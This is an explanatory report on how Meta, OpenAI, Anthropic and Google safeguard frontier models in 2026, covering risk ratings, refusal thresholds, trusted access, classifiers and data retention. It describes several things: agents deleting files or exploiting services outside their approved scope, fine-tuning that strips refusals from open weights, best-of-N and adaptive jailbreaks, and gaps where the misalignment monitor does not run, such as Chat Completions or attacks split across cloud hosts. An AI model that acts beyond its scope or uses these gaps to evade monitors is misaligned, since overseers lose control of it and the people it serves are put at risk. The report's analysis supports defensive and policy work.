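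Meta reached a similar result in October for Muse Wonder, which it offers through its API and its coding product, Muse Code. According to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026), Meta could not rule out that the model posed high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, but rated the risk remaining after safeguards as moderate or lower.

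### What the biological limits allow

Meta can deploy a model rated "high" if it shows that the safeguards work well enough for the planned deployment. Its example for biology uses BioTIER, a set of requests that a model should refuse because the answers could help someone make a biological weapon. The product must refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time. The minimum is 40 per cent under each of a typical set of jailbreak attacks.

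A product could meet this standard while giving unsafe answers to 100 of the 501 requests in the version of BioTIER that Meta used in April when they are asked plainly, and to 300 when they are jailbroken. If 60 per cent of jailbroken requests succeed, an attacker who is refused can reword the question or try another jailbreak, and will probably get an answer soon.

Meta presents the minimum figures as an illustration and may raise them for a riskier model or deployment. It also has other safeguards, such as monitoring users' behaviour over long periods. Its products have done far better than the minimum. In April, Meta measured 98.0 per cent safe responses to plain requests and between 92.6 and 99.2 per cent under five kinds of attack. In July, Muse Spark 1.1 scored 97.7 per cent on plain requests and 96.8 per cent under attack. Under the published minimum, however, Meta could weaken its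 safeguards considerably before it had to stop a release.

The result also depends on which attacks Meta includes. In April it used fixed templates, such as hiding a request in a poem or a passage from an encyclopedia, but a determined attacker would adjust to the model's replies. In a separate test of general harmful requests, attacks that adapted over several turns succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time against Muse Spark without its product safeguards. Meta planned to explore adaptive attacks for its biological tests too.

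### When "critical" depends on the safeguards

Meta describes its risk ratings as assessments of a model before safeguards. This description fits "high", which means that deploying the model without safeguards could contribute substantially to a catastrophe. "Critical" is more complicated because a model can qualify in two ways. Either continuing to develop it could contribute substantially to a catastrophe, or deploying it could "uniquely enable" one in a way that Meta cannot mitigate in the proposed deployment. "Uniquely enable" means that the model would be the essential factor.

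Part of Meta's risk rating depends on whether the company can mitigate the risk, so Meta cannot assign the rating before considering safeguards. For example, a model that would be the essential factor in a biological attack is rated "high" if the developer plans to offer it through an API, where classifiers and account checks can control the risk. The same model is "critical" if the developer plans to publish the weights and has no safeguard that would still work after release. The developer could lower the rating by cancelling the open release, without changing the model.

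The reasoning behind this is sensible, since a danger that nobody can contain calls for a stronger response. But a critical rating also restricts development. Meta explains that a critical model would need such tight security that ordinary development, in which many people work with the model, could not continue. Those restrictions make sense for a model that is dangerous in the laboratory, but they are harder to justify when the only problem is an unsafe release plan.

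Meta's rule for deploying a critical model is also partly circular. In April 2026, Meta replaced "stop" with "develop with mitigations", and it now allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". But a model may be rated critical because safeguards cannot reduce the risk that far in the proposed deployment. Meta would then have to change the plan or find a new safeguard. It could avoid the confusion by always giving two ratings, one for the model without safeguards and one for the risk that remains with safeguards in each planned deployment. Its launch reports already come close to this.

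### Why open weights are the hardest case

The Frontier Model Forum groups safeguards into five types, most of which stop working or become easy to remove in an open release:

- **Detection and intervention:** The developer can no longer run classifiers or monitor use, though a company that hosts the model may add its own.
- **Access control:** The developer cannot check users' identities, limit their use or ban them.
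- **Behavioural training:** The model's refusals are part of the weights, but users can train them away.
- **Capability limits:** Filtering dangerous texts out of the training data may leave gaps in the model's knowledge, but users can fill them through prompts or fine-tuning. Attackers may also be able to reverse "unlearning", the removal of knowledge after training, with a small dataset.
- **Support for outside defenders:** Warnings and defensive tools remain useful, but they do not restrict the model.

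A developer that releases a model's weights also loses the chance to correct a mistake. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* criticized Meta's Llama models for this in 2024. People could jailbreak closed models too, but the developers of those models could block new jailbreaks and ban abusive users. Meta could not stop anyone who already had the Llama weights. Transformer cited a study in which researchers removed Llama 2's safety training for only $200.

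A high refusal rate is weak evidence that an open release is safe, because a capable attacker can remove the refusals and train the model further. The developer needs to know what the model can do after those changes.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out two questions: whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach the High threshold in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

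In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while the model kept its general abilities.

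For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions and laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 model had planted errors in some of the protocols for the new model to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it with a command line on capture-the-flag exercises at school and university level, and kept the professional-level exercises for the final test.

The training improved many of the biology scores, but the model remained behind o3 on OpenAI's internal tests overall, and o3 was itself below High. The model beat o3 on one biology test, by one point. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. In outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either area.

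Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. They did not retrain the other open models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those models could become. That would make gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was.

OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss. In testing, the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar model without that reduction, so halving the data had apparently provided little protection.

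This fine-tuning test is much better evidence than a refusal test, but it covers only the methods and budget that the researchers tried. Attackers can return to the same weights years later with better tools. The researchers also left out self-improvement because they thought the model was too far below the High threshold for fine-tuning to matter.

Wallace and colleagues gave extra weight to the comparison with other models because OpenAI could do little to intervene after release. The comparison matters because withholding a model achieves less if people can already download an equally capable one. But it could also justify a gradual rise in risk if each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last and then becomes the standard for judging the next.

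Meta uses a different baseline. Its cyber scenarios compare an attacker's costs with what would be possible without frontier AI, so a new model is not acceptable just because a dangerous rival model already exists. Meta took a similar approach to chemistry and biology in April, when it rated Muse Spark "high" even though one open-weight model matched it on tasks about carrying out an attack. Both models gave at least possibly useful help on 12 of the 13 tasks.

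OpenAI's 2025 result has little bearing on current models. OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because even the retrained version stayed below High, but it now rates even its smaller GPT-5.6 models High. If it considered publishing the weights of one of those models, the answer to its first question would be yes even without retraining.

Meta has since published a much larger open model, Muse Spark Open. Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* reports that it has 816 billion parameters, is designed for coding and agentic work, and was released on 15 October 2026. Meta gave it extra safety training to make it harder to misuse when no other guardrails are in place. This should help against people who use the model unmodified, but the gpt-oss experiment suggests that a skilled attacker could remove most of the benefit. If Muse Spark Open is as capable in biology as the closed Muse Spark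 models, which Meta rated "high", Meta's rules require safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower" even against someone who can retrain the model. Refusal training alone is unlikely to achieve that.

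## One model released with different safeguards for different users

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can run the same model behind strict filters for the public and looser ones for, say, a power company's security team. It can't do this after an open release. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both offered their strongest models this way through trusted access programmes, which give vetted users a model with some safeguards relaxed.

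A defender and an intruder may make the same request, as in the earlier example of the hospital's network. If one rule applied to all users, the developer would have to either refuse the defender or help the intruder.

### How Fable 5 handles a request

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its first "Mythos-class" model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software through Project Glasswing. On 9 June, Anthropic released a new model under two names, Claude Fable 5 for general sale and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. The two have the same weights and price, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards.

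Classifiers check every request to Fable for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which here means collecting a model's answers on a large scale to train a rival. Fable answers the request unless a classifier flags it. Flagged requests go to a fallback model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was Anthropic's next most capable model at the time, and the user gets a notice.

The cyber classifiers cover the writing of exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). They also cover other stages of an attack, such as scouting a network or moving from one machine to the next, because Mythos-class models can carry out several stages by themselves.

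Anthropic had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable, it sends most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, because it was worried about well-resourced groups doing high-risk research and about how much practical science the new models could do. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus shell used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for this. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier that sees only the question has little information about which purpose the user has in mind.

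Requests used for distillation may be on entirely harmless topics, but Anthropic is concerned that a rival could use them to copy much of Fable's ability into a new model and release that model without safeguards.

With a fallback model, users lose less when a classifier flags a harmless request. A student with a harmless chemistry question, for example, still gets a good answer. But Opus 4.8 also receives the requests that the classifiers were right to flag, so the arrangement's safety depends on Opus's own safeguards and its more limited abilities. One of Anthropic's outside testers found that Fable's safeguards against harmful cyber requests were more robust than those of Opus 4.8.

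### What Anthropic's figures measure

Anthropic reported that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In the other sessions, Fable performs about as well as Mythos 5.

This figure includes requests that the classifiers were right to catch, so it is not a false-positive rate. But most of the flagged sessions are probably harmless, since attackers are rare. Suppose Fable has a million sessions, 100 of them come from attackers, and the classifiers flag 4 per cent of the total. Even if the classifiers catch all 100 of those sessions, the other 39,900 they flag come from other users.

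An average also doesn't show which users are most affected. Someone who uses Fable to write marketing copy may never see the fallback model, while a biologist may see it all day. There are too few biologists to move the average much.

Anthropic's red-team results were mostly good:

- Participants in a public bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many different forbidden requests.
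- Outside red-teaming organisations had not found one for long agentic tasks either, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.
- An outside partner sent single-message requests for help with planning attacks, writing exploits and avoiding detection. Fable complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

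In another test, the classifiers stopped Fable from making any progress on a set of offensive cyber tasks. This result is less informative about real use, because nobody was trying to evade the safeguards and Anthropic had set the system to block flagged requests outright. A real user whose request was flagged would instead have received whatever help Opus 4.8 would give.

The Institute's early progress is the most important of these findings because it came from a skilled team with little time. Anthropic accepts that it probably cannot prevent every universal jailbreak. It wants the remaining ones to be so slow and expensive to find that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely. Detection requires records of what users do, so Anthropic keeps all Mythos-class traffic for 30 days.

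### Who gets Mythos 5

At launch, everyone with access to Mythos Preview could upgrade to Mythos 5 with the cyber safeguards lifted. Anthropic was adding partners periodically in consultation with the US government. It also planned a programme through which cybersecurity organisations could apply "in a more systematic manner". Until then, Anthropic vetted users largely by choosing whom to invite, and its launch announcement gave no detailed criteria.

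Anthropic planned a different version for a small number of researchers from life science organisations, removing the biology and chemistry safeguards but keeping the cyber safeguards. Each group of vetted users therefore gets an exemption only for its own field. A drug company does not need to attack networks, and anyone who stole one of its accounts would still face the cyber classifiers.

Some safety evidence applies to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic found that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, was low and close to that of Opus 4.8. It expected Fable 5 to be similar because the underlying model is the same. Anthropic also suspended access to both products at one point, so vetted users, including defenders, lost the model along with everyone else. It later restored access to both.

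Anthropic has since updated both product lines, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The latest versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, date from November. The figure of under 5 per cent applies to the June release. Anthropic had said from the start that it wanted to narrow the classifiers, and any change to them or to the mix of customers would change how often they are triggered.

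### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical

OpenAI rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

Some of the strongest evidence about GPT-6 Astra came from tests on widely used software, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes. The company's experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas or steer its research. Astra had the source code, standard research tools and up to 64 helper agents. It produced a working attack on a browser in 29 hours, although the test version lacked some of the usual defences. OpenAI then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test,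 it gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

Irregular, which also tested Muse Spark, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not break into any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of the higher rating refers to "many" hardened systems, and its experts had shown success on two. OpenAI could have argued that Astra fell just short, so choosing the higher rating was cautious.

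OpenAI paused some of Astra's training while it built the safeguards the rating requires. It planned for both malicious users and a model that takes harmful action on its own. Trusted access helps only with malicious users, because checking users doesn't show how the model will behave.

### Standard access, stricter accounts and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September 2026. With standard access, Astra can help with defensive work such as reviewing code for security flaws, but it blocks exploit creation, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

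Several layers enforce this limit. OpenAI has trained Astra to refuse harmful requests. A fast classifier sends conversations about cybersecurity or biological and chemical risks to a slower reasoning model, which can block the answer. In higher-risk cases, another system scans Astra's internal activity for warning signs as Astra writes, and can hold back the text while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

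OpenAI also trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which it switches on for accounts that it judges to be higher risk. Signs of risk can include repeated attempts to chain exploits or to search for flaws on a large scale. For these accounts, Astra refuses most of the dual-use cyber requests (those that could serve either attack or defence) that it would normally accept, and OpenAI's monitors examine more context.

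A security researcher might also do these things, so OpenAI may respond to a suspicious account by inviting its owner to apply for trusted access. It can also add monitoring, restrict the account or ban it.

On 10 August, OpenAI divided Daybreak, its trusted access programme for cybersecurity, into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends for most defenders, provides the company's general models with fewer restrictions. Daybreak Red adds models specially trained for security work.

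Organisations can apply for Daybreak for their teams, and individuals can apply after verifying their identity. OpenAI also relies on legal attestations, limits on approved uses, and monitoring. From 1 September it required individual members to use hardware security keys, physical devices that make a stolen password much less useful. Anyone who does not turn on the extra account security gets only standard access to Astra. Approved defenders did not get Astra's advanced cyber functions immediately, as a small group of testers tried them before OpenAI extended them to Daybreak Blue.

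Blue greatly increases the share of requests Astra completes for some tasks but barely changes it for others. With standard access, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests for proof-of-concept exploits, which demonstrate that a flaw is real, compared with 92 per cent with Blue. For requests to test an organisation's defences by attacking them, the figure rose from 7.4 to 76.9 per cent. But in a separate test of more advanced offensive work, Astra completed only 3.5 per cent of requests even with Blue.

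In August, OpenAI described Blue as removing the system-level guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving only the model's own refusals. It describes Astra as more restrictive. Trusted users get help with a narrow range of additional dual-use tasks, but OpenAI keeps the monitoring on and still blocks the most dangerous requests.

OpenAI has a similar programme for biology, but it is open only to organisations. OpenAI checks the institution and the intended use, then allows higher-risk answers for legitimate research.

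### What the 91.5 per cent figure means

Before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of disallowed requests in a cyber jailbreak test, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra therefore gave about four-fifths fewer unsafe answers.

The test used a fixed set of hostile prompts, written by other AI models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. OpenAI tested Astra without the classifiers and monitors that protect the public product. The 8.5 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong or how often attacks on the finished product succeed.

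The comparison with Sol exaggerates Astra's advantage because the prompts came from attackers aimed at older models. This effect can be strong. In the same kind of test for biology, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 5.8 per cent of the high-risk prompts, which OpenAI attributes to how it built the test, while Astra refused 97.3 per cent. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training, to check that Astra had not merely learned to recognise its training examples.

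A score of 91.5 per cent would be poor protection on its own. An attacker who made five independent attempts would have about a 36 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI relies on the other layers to stop most of the attempts that get through. Four private red-teaming organisations tested the model with its safeguards and found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new ways to get help with exploits, but they had access to Astra's private reasoning and to internal safeguard policies, which outsiders cannot see. OpenAI added protections against the methods they found.

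### GPT-6 Cyber

Daybreak Red gives its users models with different weights, which goes further than changing the filters. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training GPT-5.6 Sol further on security work and teaching it to refuse less. On the test of advanced offensive requests, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0 per cent, while Sol completed 1.5 per cent with standard access and 2.0 per cent with Blue. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) points out that OpenAI still rated GPT-5.6-Cyber only High.

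Its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November and is rated Critical, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). It completed 95 per cent of the tasks on a test of attacks against remote systems, while Astra with Daybreak Blue refused every one. OpenAI offered GPT-6 Cyber first to a limited number of Daybreak Red customers.

A specialist model with few refusals needs other safeguards. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) lists stricter identity and account requirements, more monitoring for rule-breaking, and more frequent check-ins with OpenAI when someone requests a high-risk action. OpenAI also trained the model, including with a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, to stay within the systems a customer has authorised it to test.

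This training matters because an honest customer's agent could still attack the wrong company. In tests without special instructions about scope, GPT-5.6-Cyber avoided exploiting services outside the approved scope 94.49 per cent of the time, compared with 99.93 per cent for GPT-6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber had no failures when given the instructions.

Because its Cyber models have separate weights, OpenAI had to assess each one's capabilities again, whereas Anthropic could use much of the same evidence for both Fable and Mythos. But separate weights let OpenAI train its specialist model on when to help and where to stop, which is hard to do by removing a filter.

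### Gemini 4 Argon

Google took a simpler approach with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model. On 30 September 2026 it announced that it would withhold the model from the public for now and release it only on a restricted basis, as Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. Google already had a vetted programme for defenders using another model, Flash Cyber, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

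Google then released other models in the same family. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, ending with Gemini 4 Neon. Google does not appear to have announced a general release of Argon by early December.

A developer that withholds a model from the public does not need a classifier to separate dangerous requests from harmless ones, but the public also cannot use the model for work that poses no serious risk. With Fable, Anthropic uses a weaker model only for flagged requests, while Google's approach gives the public the weaker model for all requests.

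### How the designs compare

| Offering | Who gets it | What is relaxed | Main monitoring | If a harmless request is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Any customer | Nothing | Classifiers and 30-day records | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners | Cyber safeguards | 30-day records | No cyber fallback |
| GPT-6 Astra, standard | Any customer, with stricter limits for higher-risk accounts | Nothing | Monitors for misuse and misalignment | Refusal, block or pause |
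| GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Much defensive and some offensive testing | Same monitors, with extra account security | Refusal, block or pause |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Selected Daybreak Red customers | Most authorised offensive testing | Extra monitoring and check-ins | A few refusals remain |

The largest difference for ordinary customers, shown in the last column, is that a flagged Fable session continues with a weaker model, while Astra may refuse or stop. The fallback suits a chat, where a slightly worse answer is usually better than none. It may suit a long agentic job less well, because changing models halfway through could affect the quality of all the later work. OpenAI's monitors can also stop Astra because of something the model did, and handing the job to another model would not undo that action. How an interrupted task continues depends on the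 app or API.

When a dangerous request gets through, both companies depend on noticing it later. Anthropic can search its stored traffic for attacks spread over many requests, and OpenAI can restrict or ban the account. Neither response helps much if a single answer was enough to cause harm, so both companies put most of their effort into preventing harmful answers.

### False positives, blocked defenders and unequal access

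More cautious safeguards usually block more harmless requests. SecureBio tested Astra with its safeguards on and found that it refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also blocked 4.7 per cent of harmless requests, up from 1 per cent.

Before the launch, OpenAI warned customers that the checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Fouad Matin, who works on safety at OpenAI, defended the limits to reporters. He argued that the same abilities that help defenders could make attackers more effective if the safeguards were inadequate (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*). OpenAI plans to adjust the safeguards over time and to widen access through Daybreak. Anthropic has responded to similar complaints by saying that it chose broad classifiers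 to release Fable sooner and that it will narrow them.

Delay can do harm in an emergency. Hugging Face's staff could not use frontier models while responding to the July break-in, according to Alex Goller of the security company Illumio. Goller, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*, thought Daybreak Blue would fix this. It can do so only for organisations that joined before an attack or can get approval within hours.

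Some researchers consider even Blue too restrictive. They told TechCrunch that its limits put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models without guardrails, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. How strong this objection is depends on how far the open models lag behind Astra. If they cannot yet do what Astra does, the limits still keep Astra's most dangerous abilities away from most attackers.

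Access also favours people with institutions behind them. A large bank can submit an application, manage security keys and show why it needs the model. A volunteer who maintains widely used free software may find this harder, and an independent biologist cannot join OpenAI's biology programme. OpenAI has tried to reach more defenders in other ways. Its *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion in credits for them. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a scheme in which approved security firms use the restricted models on behalf of clients, who get the findings without direct access to the model. This helps organisations that can hire such a firm and leaves OpenAI with fewer users to vet.

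Vetting has limits too. An identity check can confirm that an applicant works for a hospital, but it cannot predict what the applicant will do later or who else might use the account. OpenAI includes stolen trusted accounts among the threats it plans for and uses the hardware keys to guard against this. A stolen Daybreak Red account would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary one, so checks need to become stricter as safeguards become looser.

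Trusted users also give up some privacy. In late October, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from personal accounts to improve its models, even if they had opted out of sharing it. Some members feared they would be training a competitor to their own businesses. Matin told Johnson that members could still opt out of model training and that OpenAI would use the data only for safety purposes, such as preventing abuse. OpenAI has good reason to watch high-risk work closely, but a security researcher's sessions may contain details of unfixed flaws.

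### Anthropic's pause on new releases

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. According to Freedom Bunker, the pause will last until Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse. The company has separately decided to delay training its next model.

This is a change from June, when Anthropic accepted overly broad classifiers to release Fable quickly. Making a classifier broader can compensate for its imprecision, but as a model becomes dangerous in more subjects, the developer has to send more requests to the fallback model, and customers get less benefit from the new one. At some point it makes more sense to improve the classifiers before release.

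The pause applies to new models, so Fable 5.2 can stay on sale. The word "general" also seems to leave Anthropic free to give a new model to vetted users, as it did with Mythos Preview in April. If Anthropic does so, the gap between what they can use and what everyone else can use will widen until the pause ends.

Amodei acknowledged that holding back models had led to "costly delays", Scripps News reported. Rivals don't have to wait, and Google had released Gemini 4 Neon less than two weeks earlier. Anthropic has said that the end of the pause depends on how well its filters perform. Unless it publishes the detection and false-positive rates it wants to reach, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the filters have improved enough or the company has decided it can't wait any longer.

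## Safeguards across apps, APIs, cloud hosts and age groups

Two customers with the same model and the same permissions can still get different safeguards if one uses an app and the other an API. Many safeguards depend on designing the interface, storing the conversation or knowing something about the user. An AI company does all three in its own app, but over an API, another company mostly does them.

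### When the monitor stops Astra

OpenAI's misalignment monitor for Astra looks for an agent going beyond its instructions, for example by deleting files the user wanted to keep. It checks the model's private reasoning as well as its actions, and can halt the task. In ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding product, the user may be able to review the action and let the agent continue. In the API, the task stops, as OpenAI warned before the launch.

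The API itself has two main interfaces, and the monitor treats them differently. The table combines OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, with its help article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

| Where Astra runs | Monitored? | Can OpenAI stop the task? | Can the user resume it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or Codex | Yes | Yes | Sometimes, but not on mobile or with zero data retention |
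| Responses API, linked requests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Responses API, separate requests | Yes | No, but it can send an alert | Nothing to resume |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | Nothing to resume |

Separate requests are a problem because the customer's software resends the conversation each time without indicating that request 40 continues request 39. OpenAI can link the requests, and so block the next step, only if the customer uses a connection that stays open, or lets OpenAI carry the model's reasoning forward or condense a long conversation.

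OpenAI leaves the monitor off in Chat Completions because Astra cannot reason and use tools at the same time there. Other safety checks still apply. However, a customer could in effect build an agent by writing software that runs commands from Astra's ordinary text answers, and OpenAI would see only a text conversation.

OpenAI can't stop some API tasks because of how the product is designed, but the design is only part of the reason nobody can resume the tasks OpenAI does stop. OpenAI could let the customer's software send back an approval, but a developer could program that software to approve everything, and an API task may run overnight with nobody watching. In ChatGPT, OpenAI can ask a person instead. Because a stopped API task can't be resumed, a false alarm ends the job, and OpenAI acknowledges that a flag does not prove the agent did anything wrong. It advises API customers to have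 someone compare the agent's work with what they wanted, and not to retry automatically.

On every surface, the monitor runs alongside the agent, so a harmful action may be complete before OpenAI detects it. API customers often run the tools on their own machines, so even when an alert confirms that OpenAI has registered a block, they still have to check whether their own software has stopped.

### Customers who want nothing stored

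Large organisations often start with more restrictive settings than individuals. Futurum Group noted that enterprise access to Astra was off at launch until an administrator enabled it. This default gives a company time to decide who needs the model and what it may connect to.

Data retention has caused much more trouble. Some banks, hospitals and law firms want "zero data retention", under which the AI company discards their prompts and the model's answers after processing them. Classifiers that check one request at a time can still work under these terms, but safeguards that search for patterns across many requests need a record of those requests.

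Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt. Even if the safeguards stop 99 per cent of independent attempts, an attacker who makes 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one through. A system that analyses all 300 together is much more likely to recognise the attack.

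This is why, in June, Anthropic applied its 30-day retention rule for Mythos-class models to other companies' platforms as well as its own. The rule affected organisations that had zero retention, but not consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already stored. Anthropic promised these organisations that staff could not read stored conversations by default, that only a small group of approved reviewers could open flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log would record each access.

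Many customers still objected to the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its internal use of the models. The headline overstates the change, because Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of late November, still set a default 30-day minimum retention period for every Fable and Mythos model from version 5 to 5.2. Eligible customers can temporarily use the Fable models with zero retention for their own internal applications, but classifiers and enforcement still apply to their traffic.

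The exemption gives up some safety. Limiting it to internal applications keeps out most outsiders, but Anthropic has seen attackers steal business customers' login details, and it says such thefts are hard to detect without monitoring traffic over time.

*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's longer-term answer, a system it designed with more than 100 companies. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that this requires customers to staff the alert queue. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn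 2026.

OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have zero retention. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (August 2026), OpenAI promised to keep offering this option. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns in data that the customer stores or holds the encryption keys to. OpenAI's staff learn the category and severity of an alert, but they cannot read the conversation unless the customer chooses to share it.

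OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to restrict an account, but it may have to act on an alert without seeing the evidence. Anthropic's system sends the flag to the customer, which works well for a bank with a rogue employee or a stolen password. It would achieve little if the customer were itself a front for attackers, and Anthropic does not explain in its announcement what happens when a customer ignores a flag.

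OpenAI's promise has exceptions too. Its API data terms let it withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models, with written notice. Its staff may then read conversations that its classifiers flag, if they need to do so to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI also keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, whatever the customer's settings.

Customers who choose zero retention for privacy lose some features. Several parts of OpenAI's API that store files, conversations or agents' work are not eligible for it. When the monitor stops Astra, these customers also don't get the detailed explanation or the option to resume.

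### Azure, Bedrock and Google Cloud

Many companies buy AI models through a cloud host they already use. OpenAI announced Astra for Microsoft Azure and Amazon Bedrock as well as its own API, and Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. The developer, the cloud host and the customer may each hold part of the information needed to detect misuse.

Anthropic applies its retention rule to the model wherever a customer buys it. The default arrangements still differ in who holds the data.

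| How the customer buys Claude | Where it turns on retention | Who holds the retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from Anthropic | Each workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Each workspace | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Its Bedrock settings | Stays in AWS |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Its Google Cloud settings | Stays in Google Cloud |
| Microsoft Foundry | Each Azure subscription | Anthropic's retention page does not specify |

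Amazon's customers can buy the same model in two ways, and their choice determines which company holds their records. Likewise, a programmer who connects Claude Code through Bedrock gets Bedrock's retention settings.

It is less clear who runs the classifiers. Anthropic states that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems cover all traffic, so a customer should not be able to avoid the filters by switching to a cloud host. But its retention documents do not specify whether Anthropic or the host runs the classifiers on each platform, or which of them investigates and bans abusive accounts. OpenAI's guide to the misalignment monitor covers OpenAI's own API and does not mention Azure or Bedrock. A company that relies on the monitor would need to ask its host whether the monitor runs there and who receives the alerts.

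This matters most when an attacker divides a job between platforms. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes a user who combines individually permitted steps across accounts and products. If the attacker looks for a flaw through one host and writes the exploit through another, neither host has the whole record. Detecting the attack would require combining warning signs from both, which is harder when data is stored with the host or the customer. Anthropic intends its new enterprise controls to work the same way through all three clouds, which would give customers consistent terms but would not by itself solve this problem.

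### What companies building on an API can change

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* gives API customers sample developer prompts that change Astra's writing style, how much it tests its code, how often it delegates to other agents and how readily it acts without asking.

Some of these choices affect safety. One sample includes an instruction to keep working unless an action is clearly destructive or irreversible, and another includes an instruction not to add warnings, approval steps or safety checklists "due to hypothetical risk". These instructions make sense for a coding tool that keeps interrupting its user, but they could remove a useful pause from a product that handles payments. The misalignment monitor may not make up for this, since it looks for actions outside the user's instructions, and broad instructions authorise more actions.

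A customer's instructions cannot switch off OpenAI's classifiers or change its usage policies. Meta's tests of Muse Spark 1.1 showed the need for such limits. When given hostile developer prompts, the model provided hacking help that it did not provide in response to plain requests.

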